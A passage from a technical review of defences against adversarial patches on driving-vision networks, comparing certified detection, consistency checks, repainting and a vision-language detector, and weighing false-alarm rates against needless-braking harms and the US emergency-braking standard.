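A car cannot check whether this has happened, because it has no image of the scene without the patch. Yatsura and colleagues note that their method can guarantee labels for the image at hand only through certified recovery, which aims to output the correct label despite the patch. In one version of recovery, five copies each show a different fifth of the image, and the inpainting network reconstructs the rest. A patch can affect at most two of the copies, so it cannot overturn a unanimous vote. For patches of up to 0.5% of the image, this version lowered the mIoU of BEiT-B, a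 transformer, from 0.53 to 0.25 on clean images.

Certified defences for classifiers have the same difficulty with hidden objects. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that earlier certified detectors cannot certify an image whose masked versions receive different labels, and they propose a method that can. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser, a certified recovery method, to traffic signs, where one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes two signs. They trained the classifier on masked signs, which raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Similar training might help a segmentation network when part of a pedestrian stays visible, but not when a strip hides the whole person.

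### Certified shares, false alerts and cost

Yatsura and colleagues tested certified detection on two datasets of everyday photographs, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff-10K, against patches covering up to 1% of the image. The table gives average shares of the pixels in clean images.

| Network | Photographs | Correct and certified | Correct, but with a false alert | False alerts as a share of correct pixels |
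|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | ADE20K | 63.6% | 20.0% | 24% |
| Swin-B | ADE20K | 61.4% | 20.3% | 25% |
| PSPNet | ADE20K | 60.6% | 20.1% | 25% |
| PSPNet | COCO-Stuff-10K | 47.1% | 21.4% | 31% |
| DeepLab v3 | COCO-Stuff-10K | 46.6% | 21.9% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Both measured shares must be fractions of all pixels, because horizontal strips change both without changing their sum. However, the paper describes its false alert ratio, about 20%, as a fraction of the correctly labelled pixels.

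With so many false alerts, a system that flagged an image over a single alert would flag practically every clean frame. A carmaker could instead require alerts on more than 30% of the pixels, but a patch could then change certified labels in up to 30% of the image, more than enough to hide a pedestrian, without setting off the alarm.

Small objects are also less protected. BEiT-B correctly labels 64% of an average class's pixels on ADE20K, and 33% are both correct and certified. For classes that typically fill more than a fifth of the picture, the figures are 71% and 57%.

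The guarantee is also narrow compared with the attacks in earlier tests. Even a 150×300 patch on a Cityscapes frame is about twice the size limit in the table. Yatsura and colleagues report that results remain good for patches of up to 5% of the image, but the defender must still choose a limit in advance. *CertMask* (2025), a later certified defence that needs less computation, leaves patches of unknown size to future work. Two posters on opposite sides of a street would also fall outside the guarantee for segmentation, because no single strip could hide both.

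Certified detection on the 2,000 ADE20K validation images took about two hours on five NVIDIA V100 data-centre processors, or 3.6 seconds per image (18 seconds of processor time). The copies are independent, so a computer with enough processors could process them all at once. If inpainting and segmentation each took 25 milliseconds per copy, a single processor would need one second for 20 copies. Yatsura and colleagues did not test on Cityscapes or with any of the real-time driving networks.

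### A fast signature and a slower consistency check

*We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) presents a fast and a slow defence against a patch that hides a person from the object detector YOLO. The fast defence relies on a signature, a trait that known patches share. Liang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a gradient method, to measure how strongly each pixel supports the class "person". The patch's pixels often supported the class most strongly, although the researchers had expected them to count against it. Their filter therefore paints the highest-scoring 15% of the pixels grey before YOLO processes the image.

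An attacker can remove this signature. Liang and colleagues adjusted their patches to lower the Grad-CAM scores while still hiding the person, and 28 of 50 adjusted patches got past the filter.

The slower defence checks YOLO's detections for a contradiction that does not depend on how the attacker made the patch. If YOLO finds a person in one region of an image, it should also find that person in a larger region that contains it. The defence starts from the small block most likely to show a person, enlarges it step by step and runs YOLO each time. It raises an alarm if YOLO detects a person and then stops detecting them as the region grows. For example, YOLO might recognise a head and shoulders but miss the person once the region includes a patch held at the chest.

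| | Signature filter | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches defeated | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Adjusted patches defeated | 22 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Clean images handled correctly | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Time per image | 85 ms | 1,520 ms |

The consistency check takes 18 times as long, but its performance hardly drops when the attacker adjusts the patch. However, Liang and colleagues adjusted the patches to evade the filter, so the check has not been tested against an attack designed to evade it. Without any changes, the check also caught all 20 images they tried from another attack, which prints the pattern on a T-shirt. It raised no false alarms in 100 images, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

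Detectors that learn what patches look like share the signature filter's weakness. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trained classifiers on clean images and images with one patch, then tested them on nine other patches. Classifiers that were perfect on familiar patches did far worse on the new ones.

The consistency check would be hard to apply to segmentation. A segmentation network relies on context, so its labels can change as more of the image becomes visible, even when there is no patch. Many clean images would then contain the contradiction that the check treats as a sign of a patch.

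### Repainting a suspicious area

A slow check can also reduce false alarms. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) does this for image classifiers. It defends against universal patches, which force a particular label, such as "toaster", onto any image. Jujutsu first finds the area that influences the label most and copies it into two other images. If both then receive the original image's label, it raises a provisional alarm, because a universal patch should work in any image.

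This test can raise a false alarm when the area contains a whole object. In one example, Jujutsu copied a chihuahua from one picture into a picture of a bird, and the classifier labeled both pictures "chihuahua", although there was no patch.

Jujutsu therefore re-examines each provisional alarm. It hides some or all of the suspicious area, repaints the hidden pixels with a generative network and classifies the result. A repainted chihuahua usually still looks like a chihuahua, so Jujutsu cancels the alarm if the label stays the same. If the label changes, Jujutsu confirms the alarm and uses the new label.

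The table shows how the results, averaged over four collections of images, depend on the share of the suspicious area that Jujutsu repaints.

| Share repainted | Patched images caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 95.9% | 3.33% |
| 25% | 37.9% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 91.8% | 0.42% |
| 75% | 95.8% | 0.72% |
| 100% | 95.9% | 0.71% |

Repainting the whole area removes almost four fifths of the false alarms and hardly any correct ones. Repainting only a quarter usually leaves enough of the patch to keep the label wrong, so Jujutsu cancels most of the correct alarms too.

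An attacker can exploit partial repainting. Chen and colleagues optimised patches to work with half their pixels missing, and these succeeded in 48% of cases on average when Jujutsu repainted half the area, and in 22% when it repainted all of it. A printed patch filmed beside a phone was easier to neutralise than the digital ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the camera's effect on the pattern. Among the frames where the printed patch fooled the classifier, Jujutsu caught it in 87% by repainting only a quarter of the area and in 96% by repainting all of it. With full repainting, however, Jujutsu raised a false alarm on 5.5% of the frames in a video without the patch.

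The provisional alarm uses a simple test but is slow, taking 346 milliseconds per image. Finding the influential area takes up almost all of that time, while the classifier needs only 5.6 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues estimate that a faster way of finding the area would cut the total to about 6 milliseconds, but they did not measure this.

Jujutsu also depends on the attacker aiming for one particular label. When Chen and colleagues tried to extend it to patches meant to cause any error, they had to drop the copying test, and the false alarm rate rose to 44%. Many patches against driving networks are meant to cause any error, so Jujutsu would need a different test for the provisional alarm before it could be used on segmentation.

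### Judging whether an object belongs in the scene

A defence that examines only pixel patterns can flag shop windows and faces as suspicious, but a person can see that they belong in a street. Jing and colleagues criticise such false detections and propose a defence based on this kind of judgement, called SATED (Semantic-Aware Training-free Explainable Defense). It combines three existing models without training any of them on patches.

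Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, first receives a description of adversarial patches as regions of limited area that are designed to mislead a vision system and differ from the scene in content and style. Following a fixed chain of reasoning, it scans the image for candidates, examines what each one shows and how it relates to its surroundings, and re-examines any that seem to belong there. It returns an explanation, the position of each confirmed patch and an instruction for removing it. SAM2, a segmentation model, then traces the patch's exact outline, and an image generator repaints the area.

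Jing and colleagues tested SATED on BiSeNet with Cityscapes images and compared it with five other defences. An image counts as damaged here if the area removed by mistake is more than a tenth of the area removed correctly.

| Defence | mIoU, 300×600 patch | mIoU, 150×300 patch | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.554 | – |
| LGS | 0.444 | 0.565 | Not reported |
| SAC | 0.501 | 0.585 | 33% |
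| Jedi | 0.438 | 0.517 | 99.8% |
| PAD | 0.502 | 0.555 | 98% |
| NutNet | 0.439 | 0.523 | 100% |
| SATED | 0.528 | 0.620 | 0% |

SATED restored the most accuracy, and only 0.4% of the pixels it removed lay outside a patch. With the smaller patch, BiSeNet was less accurate with Jedi or NutNet than with no defence. The paper gives no mIoU for clean images in this test, so how much of the lost accuracy SATED recovered is unclear. The results also can't be compared with Z-Mask's, since the same network scored only 0.220 with the 300×600 patch in that experiment.

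Most of SATED's benefit probably comes from the language model's first judgement, because SATED made few false detections even without the step that reconsiders candidates. Jing and colleagues switched that step off for four patches on the INRIA photographs of people. The step reduced the number of damaged images, out of 288 test images, from 15 to 14, 11 to 7 and 5 to 1 for three of the patches and left it at 6 for the other (counts converted from the reported percentages).

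All of these false detections come from images that contain a patch. If SATED were used as a second check in a car, it would mostly examine clean frames, but Jing and colleagues do not report how often it finds a patch in a clean street scene. In object detection, it changed scores on clean images by at most 0.5 percentage points.

SATED can also miss patches that look natural. It found 100% of the noise-like patches on Cityscapes but only 65% of one natural-looking design on INRIA. A patch on a billboard could be even harder to detect, because colourful posters are normal there. The reasoning that prevents false alarms on shop windows might lead the model to classify an adversarial poster as an advertisement. Jing and colleagues show a few successful examples from their own videos of printed patches, but they don't report a detection rate for them.

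The paper lists two NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPUs but gives no run time. SATED probably takes seconds per image on that hardware, because it has to generate a written explanation before it can outline and repaint anything.

### The cost of a two-stage design

A fast detector such as FPDA could process every frame and pass only the suspicious ones to a slow check. If it flags a share $p$ of clean frames, the average time added per frame is

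$$t_{\text{fast}} + p \cdot t_{\text{slow}}$$

With $p$ = 1% and a slow check of one second, the second term is only 10 milliseconds. But the result for each flagged frame still takes one second, during which 30 more frames arrive from the camera.

The slow check also has to keep up with the frames the fast detector flags. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false alarm rate means it must check a falsely flagged frame about every 3.3 seconds.

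| Slow check | Time per flagged frame | Average per frame | Work created by each second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.0 s | 10 ms | 0.30 s |
| Liang and colleagues' consistency check | 1.52 s | 15 ms | 0.46 s |
| Certified detection on five V100s | 3.6 s | 36 ms | 1.08 s |

In the last row, work arrives faster than five data-centre processors can finish it. With a one-second check, this happens when the fast detector flags more than 3.3% of frames.

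These averages assume that false alarms are spread evenly, but a shop window that sets off the alarm may stay in view for two seconds, producing 60 flagged frames and a minute of checking. If this happens once every 200 seconds, the false alarm rate is still 1%, but the last of the 60 frames waits about 58 seconds. To avoid this delay, the system would have to check one frame and apply the result to the rest, which requires tracking the suspicious area.

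Jujutsu's repainting left about a fifth of the false alarms in place. A slow check that did equally well on FPDA's alarms would reduce a false alarm rate of 1% to 0.2%. However, the slow check's error rate has to be measured on clean frames that FPDA has already flagged, because the reflections and posters that confuse one method may also confuse the other. Results on ordinary clean images could therefore be too optimistic.

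A slow check that runs only after an alarm cannot find a patch that the fast detector missed. If the slow check is a certified detector, running it this way also removes its guarantee, because an attacker only has to get past the uncertified fast detector. Liang and colleagues suggest running their consistency check on a sample of frames to catch unknown attacks. If the check takes one second, running it on one frame every two seconds would add an average of 17 milliseconds per frame. Any patch in view for longer than two seconds would be in at least one sampled frame.

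Leaving unflagged frames unchanged also protects accuracy. Mu found that on clean video, local gradient smoothing, which alters every frame, lowered the object detector's score by 0.08, while the two-stage ADAV lowered it by 0.02.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a fast detector paired with a slower confirming check for segmentation. Z-Mask comes close because it runs the network again only after an alarm, but this second pass produces new labels and does not recheck the alarm. Liang and colleagues did not test their two defences together.

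## What false alarms cost a driving system

A car's camera takes tens of thousands of frames an hour, and almost none of them contains an adversarial patch, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag hundreds of frames an hour. The harm depends on how many separate alarms those frames produce and on what the car does after each one.

### Alarms per hour

At 20 frames per second, a camera takes 72,000 frames an hour. The table converts several false alarm rates into driving time. The 1% rate is FPDA's setting for the printed poster, and the 0.3% rate is the upper limit from its test on 1,000 clean images.

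| False alarm rate per frame | Flagged clean frames per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 5 seconds |
| 0.3% | 216 | 17 seconds |
| 0.01% | 7.2 | 8 minutes |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

At 30 frames per second, there would be half as many flagged frames again.

Suppose a carmaker will accept at most one flagged clean frame per 1,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, the carmaker needs about 3,000 hours of patch-free driving without an alarm, or 216 million frames at 20 frames per second. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would collect this in four days, so the test is practical. The 1,000 clean images in the FPDA test correspond to only 50 seconds of video, although they show far more places than a car passes in that time.

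### How many alarms are real

Let $b$ be the share of frames that contain a patch, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{patch} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one frame in a million contains a patch, the detector catches 95% of those frames, and the false alarm rate is 1%. A million frames then produce, on average, 0.95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,500 is correct. Detecting every patch would only improve this to one in 10,000. With detection still at 95%, lowering the false alarm rate to 1.4 in 100 million would make almost 99% of alarms correct.

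The real share of patched frames is unknown, and one in a million may be far too high. If a poster stays in view for three seconds, it appears in 60 frames, so at that rate a car would pass an adversarial poster every 830 hours, or every two or three years for someone who drives an hour a day. If patches are a thousand times rarer, only about one in 16 alarms would be correct, even for the detector with one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

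### Requiring several flagged frames in a row

A driving system can react only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have a one in a million chance of falsely flagging any given three frames in a row. The system would then react to a false alarm about once every 14 hours, instead of 720 times an hour if it reacted to every flagged frame.

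But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so false alarms tend to come in runs. In the table, the false alarm rate stays at 1% while the chance that the frame after a flagged one is also flagged varies.

| Chance that the next frame is flagged too | Average length of a false alarm | False alarms per hour | Those lasting three frames or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 frame | 713 | 0.07 |
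| 50% | 2 frames | 360 | 90 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 72 | 58 |
| 98% | 50 frames | 14 | 14 |

At 90%, the three-frame rule removes only a fifth of the false alarms. To cut them to 0.07 an hour, the system would have to wait for 67 flagged frames in a row. That takes more than three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels over 45 metres. A carmaker can use clean video to measure how long false alarms last, but the FPDA tests on Cityscapes used separate photographs, so they did not measure this.

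The rule also delays correct alarms. The delay is short if the detector catches the patch in nearly every frame, since three frames take 0.15 seconds and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres in that time. With a detection rate of 50% and independent errors, it takes 14 frames on average to get three alarms in a row, and the car travels 10 metres. At 30%, it takes 51 frames, and the car travels 36 metres. Misses also come in runs, as in the early frames of the poster trial.

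### Harm from needless braking

Hard braking on an open road is one of the worst things a false alarm could cause. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent, already does this sometimes when it wrongly detects an obstacle. Hard braking triggered by a false patch alarm would put the car behind in the same danger.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigates inadvertent automatic braking. In 2024, it upgraded an investigation of Honda models including the Accord and CR-V (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* concerns two other Honda models. In 2026, Hyundai recalled vehicles because software in their front cameras could trigger the brakes (*Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall*, 2026).

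| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, CR-V and others | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 incidents |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 8 people |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | Over 421,000 | 376 | 4 | 4 people |

These reports are unconfirmed. There was one crash for every 60 to 160 reports, which probably overstates the crash risk of a single needless braking, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. In all four Hyundai crashes, a closely following vehicle hit the car from behind. The larger Honda investigation lists more injury incidents than crashes, so sudden braking may have hurt some people without a collision.

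Hyundai's tuning of its camera software resembles the choice of an alarm threshold. The company described the software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, a setting that avoids misses but causes more false activations. The rate of reports that led to the recall was very low. If each vehicle had driven 200 hours on average during the 18 months in which Hyundai counted reports, the rate would have been one report per 224,000 hours. Even if drivers reported only one event in a hundred, needless braking would have occurred once in about 2,200 hours. By that standard, a patch detector that needlessly braked hard once in 1,000 hours would be too unreliable, although even that performance would require a false alarm rate of about one in 70 million frames.

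Heavy trucks have had more serious accidents. NHTSA's investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks includes 24 reports of a crash, 13 of an alleged injury and one of a death, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Truck drivers also told NHTSA that shadows had set off the brakes.

Milder slowing seems to do much less harm. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that Tesla drivers using driver assistance described sudden drops of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed, but no car stopped completely or left its lane. NHTSA investigated nearly 695,000 vehicles and closed the case in 2026 after judging the risk low. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 after software updates. Complaints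 rose when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, but they also rose after it announced a recall for phantom braking, so the number of reports depends partly on publicity.

### The US rule on emergency braking

In 2024 the United States adopted a standard for AEB that limits needless braking. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a car to pass two tests at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). Full braking on a dry road reaches roughly 0.9 g.

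Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, had asked for a limit of zero. NHTSA explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that it chose 0.25 g because very light automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind or tyre friction, and extra braking below that level is unlikely to lead to a crash.

NHTSA calls the two tests "by no means comprehensive" and holds manufacturers responsible for false activations in any situation. A vehicle that brakes needlessly too often may have a safety defect even if it passes both tests. Neither a steel plate nor a parked car resembles a colourful poster, so a carmaker could connect a patch detector to the brakes, pass both tests and still have to recall the car because it brakes for harmless posters.

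The standard's requirements do not mention adversarial patches. The closest provision requires an AEB system to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor. The system must also warn the driver if it adjusts its performance so far that it no longer meets the standard. A roadside poster does not obstruct the camera, and NHTSA distinguishes outside conditions that limit performance from malfunctions. But if the car responded to a patch alarm by ignoring the camera, and its other sensors could not meet the standard alone, it would presumably have to show the warning. If errors were independent and the false alarm rate were 1%, the warning would come on about every five seconds.

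Manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. It cited preliminary tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also add procedures for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions.

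### Possible responses to an alarm

One of the open problems that motivate Rossolini's thesis is how to respond to an attack. The options range from recording the event to stopping the car, and each requires a different level of confidence that the alarm is correct.

**Logging** an alarm leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, so a false alarm only takes up storage and reduces privacy somewhat. Logging can protect later cars, though not the one that encounters the patch. An adversarial poster should set off alarms in many cars at the same place, and an engineer can then look at the images. The same records would show which harmless shop windows cause false alarms.

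Storage may still be a problem. An uncompressed frame of 1024 × 2048 pixels takes 6.3 megabytes, so 720 flagged frames an hour would fill 4.5 gigabytes. When NHTSA considered requiring cars to record emergency braking, Volkswagen objected that most current vehicles lack the processing power and storage for camera data. Keeping one compressed frame per alarm would take much less space.

A driving system can rely on other sensors for some tasks. A printed pattern does not hide a lorry from radar, but radar cannot read a traffic light or find a painted lane. Radar also makes errors. The Land Line article describes a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks whose radar could mistake objects in the next lane for vehicles ahead.

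Ignoring the camera completely after an alarm would also discard its correct detections. NHTSA estimates that its automatic emergency braking standard will save at least 362 lives a year, but a false alarm just as a pedestrian steps into the road could remove that protection for the pedestrian. A safer response would be to keep reacting to every obstacle the camera detects but stop relying on the camera to confirm that the road is clear. The other sensors could then add obstacles the camera missed, but could not remove any it had detected.

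**Masking** also keeps most of the camera image in use, but a mask in the wrong place can hide a road user.

Slowing or stopping puts the car behind at risk. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second (14 metres) apart. The front car brakes for one second because of a false alarm, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds.

| Braking by the front car | Speed lost | Distance closed before the other driver reacts |
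|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 3.5 km/h | 1.0 m |
| 0.25 g | 8.8 km/h | 2.5 m |
| 0.9 g | 32 km/h | 8.8 m |

If the front car brakes fully for one second, the driver behind has about 5 metres left to slow by 32 km/h, which takes 4.4 metres at 0.9 g. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the driver behind will hit it, because avoiding a collision would take a gap of 21 metres. Braking at 0.1 g leaves plenty of room and gives the system time to examine more frames. But the car could not slow down every few seconds, so this response also needs a false alarm rate far below 1%.

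Automatic braking would also give attackers a new target, because a poster could set off the detector without changing any labels. In Rossolini's simulations, FPDA perfectly detected a billboard patch that did no measurable harm to DDRNet. If every alarm made cars brake hard, such a poster could cause rear-end collisions. Attackers would have much less to exploit if alarms only triggered logging or gentle slowing.

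### Patches against a complete driving system

A missed patch is dangerous only if the wrong labels change how the car drives. A complete system can correct some wrong labels with maps, earlier frames and other sensors. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested this on a closed site in Karlsruhe with a self-driving research car based on an Audi Q5. They attacked object detection, not segmentation.

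Researchers placed a printed patch under a traffic light to make the car read red as green. The car's perception system, ATLAS, runs detectors on two camera streams and combines the results with earlier frames and a map of where the lights are. They had full access to the detector and optimised their patches on images of three lights at the site. They tried patches 40, 60 and 80 centimetres wide, and the largest worked best.

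ATLAS blocked several kinds of attack:

- It filtered out traffic lights that the patch made the detector see in the wrong place.
- If the patch made a light disappear, ATLAS treated the light's state as unknown, because the map still showed a light there.
- At junctions with several relevant lights, a patch under one of them had no effect on the car's decision, because the detection of an unaffected light took precedence.

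At junctions with a single light, the patch only slightly lowered the system's confidence under a bright, clear sky, but under an overcast sky it sometimes made the system classify a red light as green. When this happened at medium distance, the car kept its speed and ran the red light.

Within 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recognised the red light again and then lost it, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres, ATLAS always recognised red, but by then the car was moving too fast to stop before the line and stopped in the junction. A patch can therefore cause hard braking as well as prevent it. A detector whose alarm switches on and off during an approach could produce the same pattern, so a car that brakes for alarms should hold its response for a short time instead of reacting to every frame.

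The test shows that a printed patch can change the behaviour of a whole vehicle, but Pavlitska and colleagues report neither a success rate nor the number of approaches. They needed detailed knowledge of the car and the place, and they conclude that the complete system was much harder to attack than a single network.

Most other studies examine only the network's output. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two object detectors and tested it on a third. On COCO photographs, the third detector's average precision was 32% with the optimised patch and 57% with a plain grey patch of the same kind. They report consistently high success with printed patches but give no rate, and their simulator test examined detections rather than driving.

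The usual accuracy scores can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a patch may shrink or split the box around a pedestrian. The standard score then counts the pedestrian as missed, although a car would probably still brake for the remaining box. They instead count an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image has no overlapping box. By this measure, their patches succeeded in up to 52% of images on detectors they had not used to optimise them. But they placed a patch on every person, which is easier than hiding pedestrians with a distant billboard.

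Their measure may be too strict in the other direction, because a box that barely touches a pedestrian might not make a car brake. Segmentation has the same problem. If the network labels half of a pedestrian as road, the mIoU falls, but the other half may be enough to make the car brake.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether a car should brake for an alarm depends on the chance $P$ that the alarm is correct. If braking prevents a crash in a share $B$ of correct alarms and causes one in a share $C$ of false alarms, it reduces the number of crashes when

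$$P\,B > (1-P)\,C$$

The table shows how often braking must prevent a crash to be worthwhile if one in 1,000 needless hard brakings causes a crash, each flagged frame counts as a separate alarm, and the detection rate is 95%.

| Share of frames with a patch | False alarm rate | False alarms per correct alarm | Crashes that each correct alarm must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10,500 | 10.5 |
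| 1 in a million | 1.4 in 100 million | 0.015 | 1 in 68,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.4 in 100 million | 15 | 1 in 68 |

In the first row, hard braking cannot be justified, because a correct alarm would have to prevent more than ten crashes. In the last row, whether hard braking is justified depends on how dangerous the patches are. A gentler response has a smaller $C$, so it can be worthwhile at a higher false alarm rate.

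The share $B$ varies widely from place to place. A poster that changes labels on a building may never affect the car's path. Universal patches on Cityscapes hardly removed any pedestrians, and in the Karlsruhe test a second traffic light was enough to prevent the wrong decision. A patch beside the only light at a junction is much more dangerous, especially for a driverless car, where nobody is ready to brake. A driving system could therefore use its map to react more strongly to alarms at such junctions and only log them elsewhere. False alarms at these junctions would need to be measured separately, because city junctions also have many harmless posters and shop windows.
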